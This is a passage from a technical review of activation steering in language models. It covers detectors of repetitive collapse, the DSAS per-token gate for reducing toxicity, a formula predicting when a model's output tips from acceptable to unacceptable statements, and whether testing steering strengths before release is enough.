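In their main experiments, Du and Tanaka-Ishii gave Qwen3-4B-Base the first 1,000 tokens of a text about Heidegger and had it generate 1,000 more. They counted a continuation as healthy if its dimension stayed above 8. At a temperature of 0.7, only 8% qualified. In their example of a collapse, entropy fluctuated well before the text began to loop, and the variety of word pairs dropped only once the repetition was obvious. The dimension, by contrast, held steady and then fell sharply.

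The dimension can also fall when the text doesn't repeat word for word, such as when the model reuses a sentence template and changes one word each time. This makes it a more sensitive detector than a count of repeated phrases. But it falls only as the path collapses, when the text is no longer healthy, so it detects collapse early but doesn't predict it.

A path confined to a small region usually has a small variance, although a loop through a few distant points can have a large one. If strong steering traps a model in this way, variance would be more likely to fall than to rise before the text becomes fully repetitive, and an alarm set for rising variance would not go off.

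The same study contains what may be the closest thing to an autocorrelation indicator in ordinary generated text. Attention draws on vectors stored for earlier tokens, known as the value cache. Du and Tanaka-Ishii looked for the directions in which these vectors persist most strongly from one token to the next, by solving

Σ_Δ u = λ Σ u

Here Σ is the covariance of the stored vectors, Σ_Δ is their covariance with the vectors one token later, and λ is the lag-1 autocorrelation along the direction u. In healthy text, the largest λ was close to 1 in most layers, and the next few were typically between 0.5 and 0.8. In a run that collapsed, the largest λ rose even closer to 1 in some layers, while the second largest dropped toward 0.

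An indicator based on the most persistent direction would therefore have almost no room to rise, and an alarm based on the second most persistent direction would have to trigger on a fall. Both changes came at about the time the collapse began, so neither gave much warning.

These directions seem to help cause the repetition. When the researchers damped every direction with a λ above 0.8, the share of healthy continuations at a temperature of 0.7 rose from 8% to 56%. Damping random directions by the same amount worked less well. The experiments did not involve steering, so repetition caused by steering might develop differently.

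### Scaling the strength for each token

Another way to avoid collapse is to steer less where steering isn't needed. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, built a gate for this purpose, known as DSAS. At each steered layer, a simple classifier estimates how much a token's activation resembles those from unwanted text. If the estimate is g, between 0 and 1, the new activation is

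(1 − g) · original + g · steered

With a global strength of 2, a token with g = 0.1 receives a push of 0.2, and a token with g = 0.9 receives a push of 1.8. To reduce toxicity, the researchers trained the gates on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences.

They compared methods at settings that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at most 3%. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 25.5% of the unsteered outputs were toxic. Ordinary steering with a difference vector reduced this to 13.7%, and adding the gate reduced it to 8.6%, with nearly the same perplexity and MMLU score.

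The gate thus widens the usable range of strengths, but it estimates whether a token needs steering, not whether steering will cause collapse. On toxic text g approaches 1, so the gate applies almost the full push. Someone still has to choose the global strength. In their sweeps, the researchers discarded settings that raised perplexity by more than 3 points, because the text had become nonsensical. The basin method of Finlayson and colleagues, by contrast, computes the strength for each token.

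Gates also make generic indicators harder to use. When the push varies from token to token, it raises the variance of the activations for a reason unrelated to stability. If a conversation moves toward a toxic subject, g stays high for many tokens in a row, which also raises the autocorrelation.

### A formula for drift within a conversation

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, propose a predictor of how many acceptable statements a model will produce before it shifts to unacceptable ones. They represent acceptable output by a vector B and unacceptable output by a vector D, each the average activation of six sample phrases. For a question about the shape of the Earth, B comes from phrases describing it as round and D from phrases describing it as flat.

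Attention gives more weight to earlier content whose vector has a large dot product with the current one. If B·D is larger than B·B, every further B statement pulls the model slightly toward D. The predicted number of B statements before the shift is

n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) · exp(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) · exp(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number. The Pᵢ are the parts of the conversation so far, and T is a constant that comes from the way attention scales its dot products. The numerator is the head start that the conversation gives B over D, and the denominator is how much of it each new B statement uses up. With a head start of 0.5 and a loss of 0.2 per statement, the shift comes after three statements.

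Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters and three prompts, about the shape of the Earth, the danger of vaccines and whether hurting people is fun. In 15 of 16 cases, it correctly predicted whether the shift would be immediate or delayed. They had set aside two other cases as too close to the boundary, and they credit the formula with 16 correct answers over all 18. Always predicting an immediate shift would have been right in 13 of the 18. A guesser with that success rate would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time, so the formula's advantage over that rule is still uncertain.

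The derivation replaces all the attention in the model with one effective unit and leaves out normalization and the feed-forward parts. In the tests, the model also generated one token before the prediction, so the formula already had some information about the answer. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), by the same two researchers, reports 19 correct predictions in 21 cases after adding a model with 12 billion parameters. The other 18 cases involve the same six models and three prompts as before. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) derives a version for any number of layers, but the core theory still omits normalization and the feed-forward parts.

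The formula describes how a model's output drifts as text accumulates, but it could perhaps be adapted to steering strength. Adding αv at the steered layer changes the balance between B and D by α · v·(D − B). Because this change is proportional to α, measurements at a low strength would predict the strength at which the balance tips before steering reaches it. But later layers respond nonlinearly, and the prediction would concern a switch between two kinds of output, not a breakdown into gibberish, unless D were built from broken text.

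### Why not test higher strengths in advance?

A skeptic can object that these predictors are unnecessary. Unlike a lake, a language model is not harmed by collapse, so a developer can steer it at every strength before release, find where the text breaks down and stay well below that point. If 300 test prompts produce no collapse at the chosen α, the true rate is probably below 1%, provided that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

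This objection seems right when the strength is fixed and the model's replies are short. The developer observes actual collapses instead of inferring them from fluctuations, and can repeat the test whenever the model changes. Three counterarguments have some merit, but they support the generic indicators to different degrees.

Users will send prompts that nobody tested. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) cautions that the best scores from a grid of layers and strengths may overstate what one preselected setting achieves in use. Fan and colleagues applied the strength that worked best for a concept on the training prompts to new prompts. It succeeded much less often than the search with SteerBoost, although the search could try up to 20 strengths per prompt. So a check on each new prompt can be valuable. A trained classifier can provide this check almost immediately, using six tokens,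 whereas a generic indicator needs a long series, which it won't have until the user has read most of the reply.

Long conversations are a better case for the indicators. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed models to be dishonest or dismissive and used steering to counteract the instructions. They chose steering strengths that kept single replies at least 90% as coherent as those of a model with good instructions. They then ran 5-turn conversations about the model's own mistakes and 10-turn emotional support conversations, with an unsteered copy of the model playing the user. Constant steering led to high repetition within and across turns, even though its strength had passed the single-reply test. Methods that steered only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary produced much less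 repetition.

A developer can respond by simulating conversations in advance, as Herbster and colleagues did, but this takes more resources and the content has to be realistic. Johnson and Huo analyzed 207,443 chatbot turns from 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The share of earlier undesirable content strongly predicted whether the next turn would be undesirable (odds ratio 4.7), while conversation length had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.04). These chatbots weren't known to be steered, but the result suggests that padding a test conversation with harmless turns would not reproduce the risk. A long conversation also contains thousands of tokens, enough for a generic indicator, although every change of subject would disturb the measurement.

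The last reply concerns strengths that change during use. If a gate can only lower the strength from a fixed maximum, as in DSAS, testing at that maximum covers much of the risk. Other controllers have no fixed maximum. One of Herbster and colleagues' methods moves each token's activation to a target position along the steering direction. Activations that start further away receive a larger push, so an unusual prompt could lead to pushes larger than any in the tests. A controller that raises α in small steps until a behavior appears would create the slow approach that generic indicators require. But it could also stop before each step and generate six tokens at the next strength for a classifier to check, so even here the indicators would mainly be useful on a model without a trained classifier.
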